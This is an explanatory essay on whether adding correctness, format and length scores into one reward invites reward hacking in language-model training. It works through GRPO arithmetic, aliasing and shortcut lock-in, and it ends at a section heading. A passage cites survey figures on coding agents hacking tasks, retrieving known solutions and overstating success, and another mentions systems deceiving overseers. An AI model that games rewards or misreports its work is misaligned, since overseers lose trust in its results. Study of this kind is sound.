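# Why combining different error signals into one reward invites reward hacking

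## Rewards, channels and reward hacking

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by scoring what it does and adjusting it so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. The score is called the reward. Developers can seldom measure exactly what they want, so they reward something close to it that they can measure. Sometimes a system learns to raise the measured score while doing worse at the real task, which researchers call reward hacking.

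Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, now tend to receive several scores for each response. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues, 2026) describes training that optimises correctness, output format and length together as now routine. Developers usually add these scores into one number before the training algorithm uses them. Some argue that adding scores is itself a cause of reward hacking, because a gain on an easy score can offset a loss on the score that matters. Some critics reply that a single well-chosen number can express any goal worth training for, so adding is harmless in principle. Others blame the individual measurements, arguing that a score that misses part of what the developer wants will invite cheating whether or not anyone adds it to another. Judging between these positions requires some knowledge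 of how training uses a model's answer to change the model.

### A model that solves mathematics problems

Suppose a developer wants a language model to solve competition mathematics problems. Given a problem, the model generates a response one token (a word or fragment of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token and draws one at random according to those probabilities, so two attempts at the same problem can differ considerably. A policy is the rule that decides what a system does in each situation. Here the policy is the model with its parameters, the millions or billions of internal numbers that determine the probabilities. Optimisation means changing the parameters to increase the average reward.

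The developer runs three automatic checks on each response. The correctness check gives 1 if the final answer matches the answer key and 0 otherwise. The format check gives 1 if the reasoning and the answer are in their required places. The length check gives 1 if the response is no longer than 4,000 tokens. This set-up is close to real practice. In *GDPO*, a paper from NVIDIA, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained models on about 40,000 competition problems with these same correctness and length checks. They used a yes-or-no format check in a separate experiment on getting models to call outside software.

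Correctness, format and length are each a channel, meaning a separate feedback signal. A response's reward profile is its list of scores, one per channel. For example, a response that has the right answer in the right format but is too long has the profile (1, 1, 0). Three yes-or-no channels allow eight profiles, and finer scales allow many more. In the software-calling experiment, correctness scores ranged from −3 to 3. In the mathematics example, correctness is the primary channel because it measures performance on the task itself. Format and length are auxiliary channels, which the developer added to encourage other properties.

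### From several scores to one number

The usual training algorithms need one number per response. Any rule that turns a reward profile into a single number is an aggregation, or scalarisation, and the commonest is the weighted sum:

R = w1 r1 + w2 r2 + ... + wK rK

K is the number of channels, r1 is the response's score on the first channel, and w1 is the weight the developer gives that channel before training. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) describes this sum, with prescribed weights, as a standard approach. The weights may be equal, as they are for correctness and length in the baseline training runs in *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization* (2026). They may also differ. When Olaleye and colleagues trained a model to call software, they gave accuracy a weight of 1.0, format 0.5 and length 0.3. With those weights, the correct but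 overlong response in the mathematics example scores 1.0 + 0.5 + 0 = 1.5.

A total of 1.5 means little on its own. It might be a poor result on an easy problem and an excellent one on a hard problem. Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning, supplies a standard of comparison by having the model answer the same problem several times. The algorithm takes each response's total, subtracts the average total of the group, and divides by the group's standard deviation, which measures how widely the totals spread. The result is the response's advantage:

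A_i = (R_i − mean(R_1, ..., R_G)) / std(R_1, ..., R_G)

G is the number of responses in the group. Here are four invented responses to one problem, with the weights 1.0, 0.5 and 0.3.

| Response | Correct | Format | Length | Total R | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.8 | +1.03 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | +0.59 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | −0.44 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.3 | −1.18 |

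The four totals average 1.1, so two lie 0.7 and 0.4 above the mean and two lie 0.3 and 0.8 below it. The squared distances add up to 1.38. Dividing by three, one less than the number of responses, gives 0.46, and the square root of that is a standard deviation of about 0.68. (This is the sample standard deviation, which Olaleye and colleagues also use; dividing by four would make every advantage somewhat larger in magnitude.) Response A's advantage is 0.7 / 0.68, or about 1.03.

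The algorithm then changes the parameters so that the tokens of A and B become more probable in that context and the tokens of C and D less probable. The size of the advantage determines the size of the change. All the tokens in a response share one advantage, so a sound step inside a wrong solution also becomes less probable. A clipping rule limits how far one update can shift the probabilities, and the standard version of the algorithm also penalizes drift from a reference copy of the model. Training repeats this cycle over thousands of problems.

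GRPO compares responses only with one another, so adding the same bonus to all four totals or doubling all three weights would not change the advantages. If all four totals are equal, every advantage is zero and the problem does not push the model in any direction; the experiments in *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization* discard such groups. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that dividing by the spread also makes the advantages larger when nearly all the responses to a problem are right, or nearly all are wrong, because the spread is then small. Scored on correctness alone, a group with two right answers out of four gives advantages of about plus and minus 0.87, while in a group with three right answers the one wrong response gets −1.5. Liu and colleagues note that some versions of GRPO, including the one used in DeepSeek-v3.2,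 leave out the division. For the table above, those versions would use 0.7, 0.4, −0.3 and −0.8 as the advantages.

In either version, the profiles affect the update only through their totals. The figure −0.44 doesn't show that response C had a wrong answer in a good layout. With equal weights, B and C would have had the same total, 2. This is a case of profile aliasing, in which different reward profiles have the same total.

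### When a higher score means a worse result

The true reward is what the designers want, and the proxy is the measurable stand-in that training raises. For the mathematics model the true reward might be sound solutions that a reader can follow, and the proxy is R. Reward hacking means raising the proxy while doing worse by the true reward. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, turned this idea into a formal definition, which they present as the first. Their definition compares whole policies. The value of a policy π, written J(π), is the total reward it can expect to collect, with later rewards counting for less. For a model that writes one response and stops, the value is simply its average R. Two reward functions, with values J1 and J2, are hackable if there are two policies π and π′ for which

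J1(π) < J1(π′) and J2(π) > J2(π′).

In words, some pair of policies comes out in opposite orders under the two rewards. A tie under one of them does not count.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate the definition with a household robot whose owner cares equally about a clean attic, a clean bedroom and a clean kitchen. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen, while the owner prefers the clean bedroom and kitchen. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen is safe. It can rate two outcomes as equal when the owner would prefer one, but it never puts them in the wrong order. Whether leaving something out of a reward is harmful therefore depends on how much the missing part matters relative to what remains.

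The definition applies to the mathematics model in the same way. Suppose, with invented figures, that policy π answers 60 percent of problems correctly, always keeps to the format, and stays within the length limit 20 percent of the time. Its average R is 0.60 + 0.50 + 0.06 = 1.16. Policy π′ also always keeps to the format, but it answers only 50 percent correctly and stays within the limit 90 percent of the time, for an average of 0.50 + 0.50 + 0.27 = 1.27. The policy with fewer right answers has the higher average, even though a wrong response can earn at most 0.8 from format and length and so never outscores a right one. Whether such a trade between channels counts as hacking depends on the true reward, which nobody has written down. If the developer cares only about right answers, the proxy and the true reward are hackable, and moving from π to π′ is reward hacking. If the developer would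 give up ten right answers in a hundred to have seventy more responses within the limit, R expresses what the developer wants and the move is not hacking.

Two reward functions are hackable on a set of policies if switching from one policy in the set to another can raise one reward while lowering the other. Skalse and colleagues make no assumption about the route optimisation takes, so hackability doesn't imply that training will find such a switch. They also prove that when the set contains all stochastic policies, any two reward functions are hackable unless they rank all policies the same way or one of them is constant.

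In a well-known early case, OpenAI trained an agent in 2016 to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners, assuming that the game's score would reflect the aim of finishing the race. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route but none directly for progress round the course. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (OpenAI, 2016) reports that the agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, ran into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players. DeepMind (2020), Google's AI laboratory, classes the target points as a shaping reward, an extra reward for steps on the way to a goal. In the terms above, they were an auxiliary channel with no primary channel beside it. The case clearly shows reward hacking, but it is a poor example of the harm in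 adding scores together because no part of the score measured finishing the race.

Ten years later, the behaviour is common in tests of coding agents, models that write and run software with little supervision. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites a finding by the evaluation group METR that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to hack in about 80 percent of its attempts at one early set of tasks. It also cites a review by the software company Cursor, in which an auditing model judged that 63 percent of Claude Opus 4.8 Max's successes on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro came from retrieving a known solution. Severe cases of overstating success or evading review made up nearly 2 percent of transcripts of real coding work. The evidence is mixed on whether more capable models hack more often. Rogero counts any unintended strategy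 that scores highly, whatever reward the model had in training, so these figures do not show whether summed channels or poor measurements caused the hacking.

### Goods without a common unit

Adding correctness and brevity together presupposes that they share a unit, and philosophers have long asked whether different goods do. Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, distinguishes two easily confused ideas. Two values are incommensurable if no cardinal scale, meaning a scale with a fixed unit such as a thermometer's, measures both. Two items are incomparable if no positive relation of value holds between them, meaning that neither is better, they are not equally good, and no other relation ranks them.

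Chang gives the example of a thrilling job offer in a city far from one's friends. There may be no unit that measures both exciting work and close friendship, in which case there is no answer to how many units of friendship the job is worth. A person can still be right to think that staying is better, all things considered. The values are then incommensurable, but the two options are still comparable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* uses "incommensurable" more narrowly, only for cases where neither item is better and they are not equally good.

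Chang's sense fits the present subject more closely, since a weighted sum needs a cardinal scale. Weighting length at 0.3 and correctness at 1.0 sets an exact rate for trading one against the other. A developer could deny that any such rate exists and still rank a correct but overlong answer above a short, wrong one. Chang also describes a separate idea, often given the same name, that for some pairs of values no gain in one makes up for a loss in the other. A weighted sum cannot represent this, because every channel with a positive weight counts towards the same total. An old defence of using one anyway comes from Aristotle, who denied that money could measure everything of value but, on Chang's reading, suggested that an agreed currency might measure goods well enough for practical purposes.

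## The case that adding signals together creates the incentive to cheat

A weighted sum lets a gain on any one error signal offset a loss on another, at a rate set by the weights. The argument against summing is that this trade-off leads to a failure that someone watching only the total would not notice.

1. A sum fixes an exchange rate between unlike errors, such as a wrong answer and a long one, whether or not anyone chose that rate.
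2. It can give very different reward profiles the same number. With equal weights, (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) both total 1.
3. Training raises the total by the cheapest available route, so scores on the easiest channel rise first.
4. Responses that satisfy the easy channel fill the training samples, and the harder channel stops telling one response from another.
5. The total no longer shows which errors the model is making, so the people watching it miss the change.

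Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) make most of this case in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*. They argue that reward hacking can occur even when every channel measures something worthwhile, unlike those who blame faulty measurement. The claims about exchange rates and shared totals are arithmetic, but how these affect training and what people notice are empirical questions, and the answers may differ from one training run to the next.

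### Exchange rates that nobody chose

Olaleye and colleagues weighted accuracy at 1.0, format at 0.5 and length at 0.3, so one right answer earns as much reward as two correctly formatted responses, or a little over three short ones. These ratios stay the same however accurate the model is. A model that solves 90 percent of its problems and one that solves 10 percent lose the same reward for each further wrong answer, although a developer might care much more about the second model's loss.

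The rates depend on the range of each score as well as the weights developers choose. In the software-calling experiment of Liu and colleagues, correctness ran from −3 to 3 and format from 0 to 1, so equal weights would make the full range of correctness worth six times the full range of format. The number of channels also matters, because small rewards add up. An example is four responses to one mathematics problem, where "tidy" means in the right format and within the length limit.

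| Response | Correct, format, length | Total with weights 1, 1, 1 | Total with weights 1.5, 0.75, 0.75 | Total with weights 1.0, 0.5, 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right and tidy | (1, 1, 1) | 3 | 3 | 1.8 |
| Right but untidy | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Wrong but tidy | (0, 1, 1) | 2 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Wrong and too long | (0, 1, 0) | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

The wrong but tidy response outscores the right but untidy one whenever the format and length weights together exceed the correctness weight. With equal weights, it wins by two to one. The middle weighting, which Yuan and colleagues tried in order to favour accuracy, gives the two responses the same score. Only the last weighting puts the right answer ahead, by 0.2. If the developer then adds a fourth yes-or-no check to that weighting, for a polite tone, with a weight of 0.3, and leaves the correctness weight unchanged, a wrong response that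 passes all three auxiliary checks scores 1.1 and a right answer that fails them scores 1.0.

If these four responses formed a GRPO group with equal weights, their advantages would be +1.31, −0.78, +0.26 and −0.78, in the order of the table. Training would make the wrong but tidy response more likely and the correct but untidy one less likely.

A developer can prevent any wrong response from outscoring a right one by giving correctness more weight than all the other channels combined. But a policy with fewer right answers can still earn a higher average reward, as in the earlier comparison of two policies under the weights 1.0, 0.5 and 0.3.

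### Different answers with the same total

With equal weights, the right but untidy response and the wrong, overlong one both total 1 and both receive an advantage of −0.78. Yuan and colleagues call this profile aliasing. *BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on training models to write image captions, proves that if GRPO sums the channels before it normalises, any change to a profile that leaves the weighted sum the same also leaves the advantage the same.

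How often ties occur depends on the scores and the weights. Three yes-or-no checks weighted 1.0, 0.5 and 0.3 have eight possible combinations of results, each with a different total, so none of them tie. With finer-grained scores, ties are possible again. If format is weighted 0.5 and length 0.3, a response can lose 0.06 on format, gain 0.1 on length and keep the same total. Even when every total is different, the update depends only on the total.

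Aliasing alone is not reward hacking, as the cleaning robot with no reward for the kitchen showed. When two responses get the same reward, the reward gives no reason to prefer either, so which one becomes more common depends on other things, mainly which is easier for the model to produce.

The Proxy Compression Hypothesis applies the same idea to rewards of every kind. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, propose it as a single explanation for the many forms of reward hacking that they survey. They suppose that the true objective depends on a rich set of features z, such as truthfulness, tone and safety, which nobody can measure completely. The evaluator that supplies the reward for a response y to a prompt x is therefore

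e(x, y) = C(z; x, y)

where C is a compression operator, a function that reduces all those features to a simple score. Because C discards information, it sorts responses into equivalence classes, groups that receive the same score despite real differences. A valid proof and a fabricated argument may fall into the same class.

On this hypothesis, compression alone does little harm. Strong optimisation then pushes the policy towards responses that score well but lack real value, because high scores are easier to get that way. Wang and colleagues add that policies and evaluators adapt to each other over repeated training, which often preserves the evaluator's blind spots. They expect the problem to grow as models become more capable, but the evidence for this is mixed so far.

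Both a sum of channels and a single channel fit the description of a compression operator. Wang and colleagues attribute compression to limited model capacity, checks that return only pass or fail, and restricted context windows (the amount of text an evaluator can take in at once). A correctness check gives both a careful derivation and a lucky guess a score of 1, so it loses information without any adding. The hypothesis therefore supports the claim that lost information invites hacking, but it gives no particular reason to blame the adding rather than the individual measurements.

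### Why the easiest channel grows first

GRPO can reinforce only what the model already produces. A response that reliably earns a modest reward will often become more likely relative to one that occasionally earns a large reward. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) analyses this in a model small enough to solve exactly, with one prompt, three kinds of response and two yes-or-no rewards, such as correctness (primary) and brevity (auxiliary). One kind of response earns nothing. An auxiliary-favouring response, such as a short guess, always earns the brevity point and also earns the correctness point with probability η. A primary-favouring response, such as a worked solution, earns both points with probability η. Otherwise it earns the correctness point with probability ρ and nothing the rest of the time.

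Suppose the combining rule f gives the two channels equal credit. Then the short guess has a higher expected reward than the worked solution by

(1 − η)(1 − ρ)(f(1, 0) − f(0, 0)).

This gap is positive unless η or ρ equals 1. With η = 0.1, ρ = 0.9 and a plain sum, it is 0.9 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.09. Li and colleagues prove that the average GRPO update eventually moves all the probability to the short guess, whatever the starting point. In one of their calculations, the worked solution starts out nine times as probable as the guess and still loses all its probability.

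The proof relies on assumptions that a developer could reject: brevity never fails, correctness sometimes does, and both count equally. It also follows the average update and ignores the random variation of real training. Equal credit is the easiest assumption to relax. If correctness has weight wP and brevity has weight wA, the same calculation gives a gap of (1 − η)(wA − ρ wP), so training favours the guess only when wA is greater than ρ wP. With weights of 0.3 for brevity and 1.0 for correctness, it favours the guess on problems where ρ is below 30 percent and the worked solution where ρ is above that. The same weights can therefore favour reasoning on easy problems and guessing on hard ones. The trade-off between brevity and correctness depends partly on the difficulty of the problem, which the developer did not set and which changes as the model learns.

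Liu and colleagues report a similar problem in practice. They write that when one objective is much easier than the others, the model being trained often concentrates on it regardless of the weights, and even a large difference in weights may not correct this. The small model doesn't support a claim that strong, because in it a large enough weight on correctness is always enough to correct the problem as long as ρ is above zero.

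Early progress on an easy channel can also be harmless. Once every response in a group has the right format, the format score adds the same amount to every total, so only the remaining channels affect the update. A model that learns the format in the first few hundred steps and correctness afterwards has learned the easier task first, which isn't reward hacking. Early progress becomes a problem only if the channels conflict, as when shorter responses leave too little room for reasoning, or if some process keeps the harder channel from recovering.

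Economists had studied the effect of rewarding one task on effort at another long before language models. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, consider a worker who divides effort between several tasks. The employer cannot observe the effort t1, t2 and so on, but receives a noisy signal x of the results, and pays

wage = α1 x1 + α2 x2 + ... + β

The worker's pay is a weighted sum of signals plus a fixed amount β. The worker's cost of effort is C(t1, t2, ...), and when each signal directly tracks effort on its task, the worker adds effort to each task until the cost of a little more equals the pay for it. Effort therefore depends on both the pay rate and the cost, just as training in Li and colleagues' model depends on both the weight and the success rate.

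Their main illustration concerns paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Tests measure basic skills, but in the example nobody can measure higher-order thinking. If the test scores contain no random error, the best pay rate for them is

α1 = B1 − B2 × C12 / C22

Here B1 and B2 are what the school gains from a little more effort on basic skills and on thinking skills, respectively. The C terms describe how the cost of effort changes, and the ratio C12 / C22 is how much effort on thinking skills is lost for each extra unit of effort on basic skills. Suppose, with invented figures, that B1 is 5, B2 is 8, and each extra hour of test preparation takes half an hour from thinking skills. The best rate is 5 − (8 × 0.5) = 1, a fifth of what the test preparation is worth by itself. If B2 is 12 instead, the best rate is 5 − (12 × 0.5) = −1, and the school would do better to discourage test preparation.

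Holmstrom and Milgrom go further and show that the best contract for a building contractor can be one that pays a fixed wage, with no bonus for finishing on time. They assume that the contractor can move attention freely between tasks and will do some work without a bonus, and that the job is worthless without qualities nobody can measure, such as attention to detail. Any bonus for finishing on time would then draw all the contractor's attention to speed and make the job worthless.

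The analogy with training is imperfect. In both examples the neglected task goes unmeasured, whereas the mathematics model does receive a score for correctness, though that score is harder to get. The teacher's effort is distorted by a gap in the measurements, which fits the rival explanation better than this one. A language model in training also has no equivalent of the fixed wage, because it learns nothing if GRPO gives every response the same reward. Their general finding, that rewarding one activity becomes less desirable as competing activities become harder to measure, still applies. It gives developers a reason to keep the weights on brevity and format low, or to leave those channels out.

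### How a shortcut takes hold

Yuan and colleagues use the term "shortcut lock-in" for the process that keeps correctness, the harder signal, from recovering. Early in training, the model learns to write short, well-formatted responses because its length and format scores improve quickly. As these responses come to dominate the samples, fewer groups of samples contain a correct answer. In a group without one, correctness adds zero to every response's total, so only format and length determine which responses score higher.

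A simple calculation shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose every problem is equally hard and the model answers each one eight times, the group size that Yuan and colleagues used. If 25 percent of its answers are right, about 90 percent of groups contain at least one right answer. If 5 percent are right, 34 percent of groups do, and if 1 percent are right, only 8 percent do. In practice, problems vary in difficulty, and the model still gets some of the easier ones right after it has stopped solving the harder ones.

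The effect on training then depends on whether the few remaining right answers are also tidy. With equal weights, a group might contain seven responses that are wrong but tidy and total 2 each. If the eighth is right and tidy, it totals 3 and receives an advantage of +2.47, which pushes training strongly back towards correctness. If the eighth is right but untidy, it totals 1 and receives −2.47, so training discourages the group's only right answer more than any other response.

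The harmful version is more likely on hard problems. Yuan and colleagues note that these often need longer reasoning, so a response is more likely to reach the generation limit before it closes the tags that the format check requires. It then loses both the format and length points. Right answers to hard problems are therefore prone to this double loss, which puts them at the greatest disadvantage against a short, well-formatted guess.

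None of this makes lock-in inevitable. Random sampling can produce a correct and tidy answer at any time, and if developers penalize drift from a reference model, the penalty slows the move to the shortcut. Yuan and colleagues describe a local optimum, where small changes lower the reward even though a distant alternative would raise it, and they say that it makes recovery difficult. In their mathematics experiment, accuracy fell by about two thirds within five training steps while the total reward rose. This is good evidence that the shortcut can take over quickly, but five steps are too few to show how long it lasts.

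### Four meanings of "collapse"

Researchers use the word "collapse" for several of these events, which makes the literature confusing. Yuan and colleagues use "reward-profile collapse" to mean that adding the scores removes distinctions between channels that training could have used. That information is lost as soon as the scores are added, whether or not the model later behaves badly.

Liu and colleagues show that when GRPO adds reward channels together, different combinations of rewards can produce identical advantages. In their example, two responses are each scored on two yes-or-no channels, so each response totals 0, 1 or 2. Ignoring order, there are six possible pairs of totals, but GRPO turns them into only two patterns of advantages. The pairs (0, 1), (0, 2) and (1, 2) all become −0.71 and +0.71, and the three tied pairs all become zero. Satisfying both channels when the other response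 satisfies neither therefore gets no more reinforcement than satisfying one. This happens because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which removes the size of the gap. Without the division, (0, 1) gives ±0.5 and (0, 2) gives ±1. Omitting it doesn't help when the totals are equal. For example, three responses can score (1, 1, 0) on one channel and (0, 0, 1) on the other, so each totals 1 and there is no update. Liu and colleagues calculate that in larger groups, omitting the division only slightly increases the number of distinct patterns. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to cover their work, calls this problem "reward collapse".

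*Reward Collapse in Aligning Large Language Models* (2023) had already used the name "reward collapse" for a different problem, one that doesn't involve combining channels. It occurs in reward models, which learn to score responses from human rankings. Training on rankings can lead such a model to produce the same spread of scores for every prompt, even when the prompts call for very different spreads.

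Li and colleagues describe a policy that abandons the task. Its accuracy falls, and it settles on one behaviour that earns the auxiliary reward, such as a guess only a few tokens long. Verma (2026) reports a similar failure in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's account of training runs on one or a few graphics processors. In this failure, which Verma calls "linear-reward collapse", the model keeps earning easy points while its correctness declines.

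Lost information does not always lead a policy to abandon its task, and a policy can fail even when no information is lost. Verma also lists a contrary finding, in which a search agent collapsed when its only reward was F1, a measure of overlap with the reference answer, but survived when it had several rewards. Another chapter reports that the agent called its search tool excessively when the reward did not cover its behaviour. The extra rewards prevented a failure in those runs, which is hard to reconcile with any general claim that adding rewards is harmful.

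### What people can see in a total

Different kinds of response can receive the same total, so someone who sees only the average total cannot tell which kind has become more common. An average that rises from 1.4 to 1.9 could reflect better mathematics or more neatly presented guesses.

But the separate scores exist before the addition, and saving them takes almost no extra resources. Yuan and colleagues discovered the fall in accuracy by plotting each channel. Verma's book advises readers to inspect the reward's components first if reward is rising while test results fall. It also mentions a reward that climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell, so the two can diverge for a long time. Whether developers notice depends on what they monitor, and there seems to be no study of how often they miss such a divergence. The last step of the argument is therefore the least supported. It is most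 plausible where a developer has many channels, or where the important one is too slow or expensive to check during training.

### Scalar reward and general AI

A broader version of the argument concerns artificial general intelligence, a system that could handle as wide a range of tasks as a person. Silver and colleagues argued that maximising a reward is enough to produce intelligence. In *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), Vamplew, Smith and colleagues reply that a scalar reward, a single number, cannot express some goals and would be unsafe even if it could produce general intelligence. They want designers to use a vector reward, which keeps a separate number for each objective.

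Part of their mathematical case is that a weighted sum can never select certain reasonable compromises, whatever the weights. Suppose a model can answer in three ways, which score (0.9, 0.1), (0.45, 0.45) and (0.1, 0.9) on correctness and brevity. A user who judges each response by its weaker score would choose the middle one. But for any two weights that add up to 1, the middle response totals 0.45 and one of the others totals at least 0.5. Alternating between the two extremes would average 0.5 on both channels, but each response would still be poor on one of them. Weighted sums also have trouble with strict priority. Weights of 4, 2 and 1 reproduce a strict order of importance for three yes-or-no checks on a single response, but on continuous scales no single number can express the rule that the slightest gain in correctness outranks any gain in brevity.

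Vamplew and colleagues also draw on biology. One region of the human brain, the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, seems to represent the value of different things in something like a common currency. It values food more when a person is hungry and drink more when they are thirsty, so the relative values change with circumstances. In an ordinary training run, the weights given to different signals stay the same throughout.

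Vamplew and colleagues begin their safety argument with an example from Silver and colleagues, in which an agent receives one point for every round pebble it collects and might eventually learn to persuade people to help, quarry new pebbles or found a company. They compare this with the thought experiment about a superintelligent machine that enslaves humanity and uses up all available resources to make paperclips. The pebble reward is dangerous because it leaves out everything else that people value, so the example is not direct evidence against adding signals together. But including safety in a weighted sum would not remove the danger, because the number of pebbles has no upper limit and enough of them would outweigh any finite penalty for doing harm. The mathematics model does not have this problem, since each of its scores has a maximum of 1.

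Vamplew and colleagues do not expect anyone to specify the right trade-offs at the first attempt, because people disagree about ethics and change their priorities. The engineers of a self-driving car must balance travel time and energy use against harm to passengers, other people, animals and property, and they are usually neither ethicists nor lawyers. If something goes wrong, a system with one objective can report little more than that its action had the highest expected reward. A system with separate objectives could show which trade-off it made and what a different one would have led to. It could also detect an unfamiliar trade-off and hand the decision to a person. Their example is a parrot loose in an automated factory whose control system has never encountered a trade-off between an animal's safety and production.

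The paper reports no experiment, so these advantages are predictions about systems that nobody had built. Vamplew and colleagues also admit that a superhuman system might deceive its overseers however its rewards are arranged. Their proposal still combines objectives, but only after the system has learned a set of policies suited to different priorities. A utility function, a rule that ranks outcomes by overall value, would then select one. An overseer could compare these policies and change the selection without training the system again.

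## The case that one number is enough

Even the system that Vamplew and colleagues propose would use a utility function to rank its policies. Defenders of scalar reward think such a ranking is all a designer needs. They believe some single number can express whatever the designer wants, even when the goal has many parts. If they are right, the failures in the earlier examples came from badly chosen numbers, and adding signals together does no harm in itself.

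### The reward hypothesis

The computer scientist Richard Sutton gave this view its standard form, the reward hypothesis, in 2004. It holds that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number, the reward, received over time. Reward in this sense is distinct from pleasure. In *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*, an account of a 2023 discussion between Sutton and the philosopher Julia Haas, Taha gives the example of an athlete who trains through pain because the reward lies in reaching a goal. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, points out that whether the hypothesis is true depends on what one counts as a goal.

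*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) makes a separate claim about abilities. It suggests that an agent maximising even a simple reward in a rich enough environment will develop perception, memory, language and the other abilities associated with intelligence, because it needs them to get more reward. A kitchen robot rewarded only for cleanliness, for example, must learn to tell dirty utensils from clean ones, remember where they are, and perhaps persuade children to make less mess. Early researchers on the board game Go set separate objectives for openings, tactics and endgames. DeepMind's AlphaZero received a reward only at the end of each game, +1 for a win or −1 for a loss, and learned all of these skills together, including new opening sequences.

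As design advice, this argument favors rewarding only the result. A Go program that earned extra points for capturing stones might learn to capture stones and lose the game. If only winning is rewarded, the program has nothing to trade against it. The advice suits Go because the rules define a win exactly and winning is all the designers want. It suits the mathematics model less well, because a reader may want a short answer as well as a right one, and a reward for correctness alone gives the model no reason to be brief. For the kitchen robot, Silver and colleagues suggest measuring cleanliness by occasional human inspection, but an inspector who gives one mark for the whole kitchen still has to weigh a greasy pan against a dirty floor.

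Silver and colleagues write that a scalar reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives, and they treat learning with several objectives as a special case of maximising reward. A critic could equally call a single objective the special case, since it is a list of objectives with one entry. Silver and colleagues' hypothesis also offers little protection against reward hacking, because an agent could become highly intelligent while collecting pebbles and do nothing that its designers value. Sutton's reward hypothesis is more relevant to whether adding signals is harmful, and it has a mathematical defence.

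### From preferences to a number

The defence rests on a theorem about choice by the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, use it to work out exactly when the hypothesis holds. The theorem applies to a person who compares gambles as well as certain outcomes, where a gamble gives each possible outcome a stated probability. The person's preferences must satisfy four axioms:

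- Completeness: of any two gambles, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Independence: someone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin toss between an apple and chocolate to a toss of the same coin between a banana and chocolate. The shared chance of chocolate makes no difference.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

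Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if there is a utility function u, which gives every outcome a number, such that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. If a gamble gives outcome h1 with probability p1, outcome h2 with probability p2 and so on, its utility is

u(gamble) = p1 u(h1) + p2 u(h2) + ...

Only one set of utilities fits the preferences, except that adding a constant to every utility, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, leaves the preferences unchanged.

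The numbers come from the person's own choices. Suppose the developer of the mathematics model considers a correct, short response the best outcome and gives it a utility of 1. A wrong response of any length is the worst outcome and gets 0. To find the utility of a correct but long response, the developer compares getting it for certain with a gamble that yields a correct, short response with probability p and a wrong one otherwise. If the developer finds the two options equally good at p = 0.9 (an invented figure), the correct but long response has a utility of 0.9.

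This procedure needs no prior unit for measuring correctness and brevity together, because the developer only compares options and the scale follows from those comparisons. That answers part of the objection that unlike goods have no common unit. But the resulting utility is not a weighted sum. Brevity adds 0.1 to the value of a right response and nothing to the value of a wrong one, whereas a weighted sum has to add the same amount in both cases. With a weight of 0.1 on brevity, it would give a reward of 0.1 to short wrong answers, which this developer considers worthless.

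### When two options cannot be ranked

Incommensurability casts doubt on only one of the four axioms, completeness. Someone who is equally happy with an apple or a banana satisfies the axiom, because indifference counts as a judgement, but someone who has no view about how the two compare does not. A small improvement to one option can distinguish these cases. A person who is indifferent between the fruits will take the apple if it comes with a little money. A person who cannot rank a career in law against one in music may still be unable to rank them after the law firm raises its salary slightly, which would mean that they never considered the two careers equally good.

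*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that a reward function can encode only goals that reject both incomparability and incommensurability. One of its examples pairs a walk on the beach with eating breakfast, which have no obvious common unit of value. The completeness axiom rules out incomparable options, but whether it rules out incommensurable ones depends on what the word means. In Chang's sense, a person may have no single unit that measures both friendship and exciting work and still be able to rank every pair of jobs. That person satisfies completeness, and if the other three axioms also hold, a utility function can represent their ranking of jobs and of gambles between them without measuring amounts of friendship. Chang's definitions also leave room for a relation between two options other than better, worse or equally good. A pair related only in that way would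 violate completeness even though the options were comparable.

The distinction matters for arguments that incommensurability is a barrier to building safe AI. McCay asks how anyone could align an agent that must choose between outcomes it cannot compare on a shared scale. He expects this difficulty to slow the automation of legal work, where decisions set justice against efficiency. If Chang is right, the lack of a shared scale does not by itself prevent a sound choice. McCay also suggests that models should learn to recognise when they face such a choice, which is a stronger point when the options cannot be ranked at all. A reward function does not identify those cases, because it assigns a number to every option.

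We can reject completeness and still keep the theory of rational choice. In 1962, the economist Robert Aumann developed a version of utility theory that doesn't assume completeness.

### Goals that unfold over time

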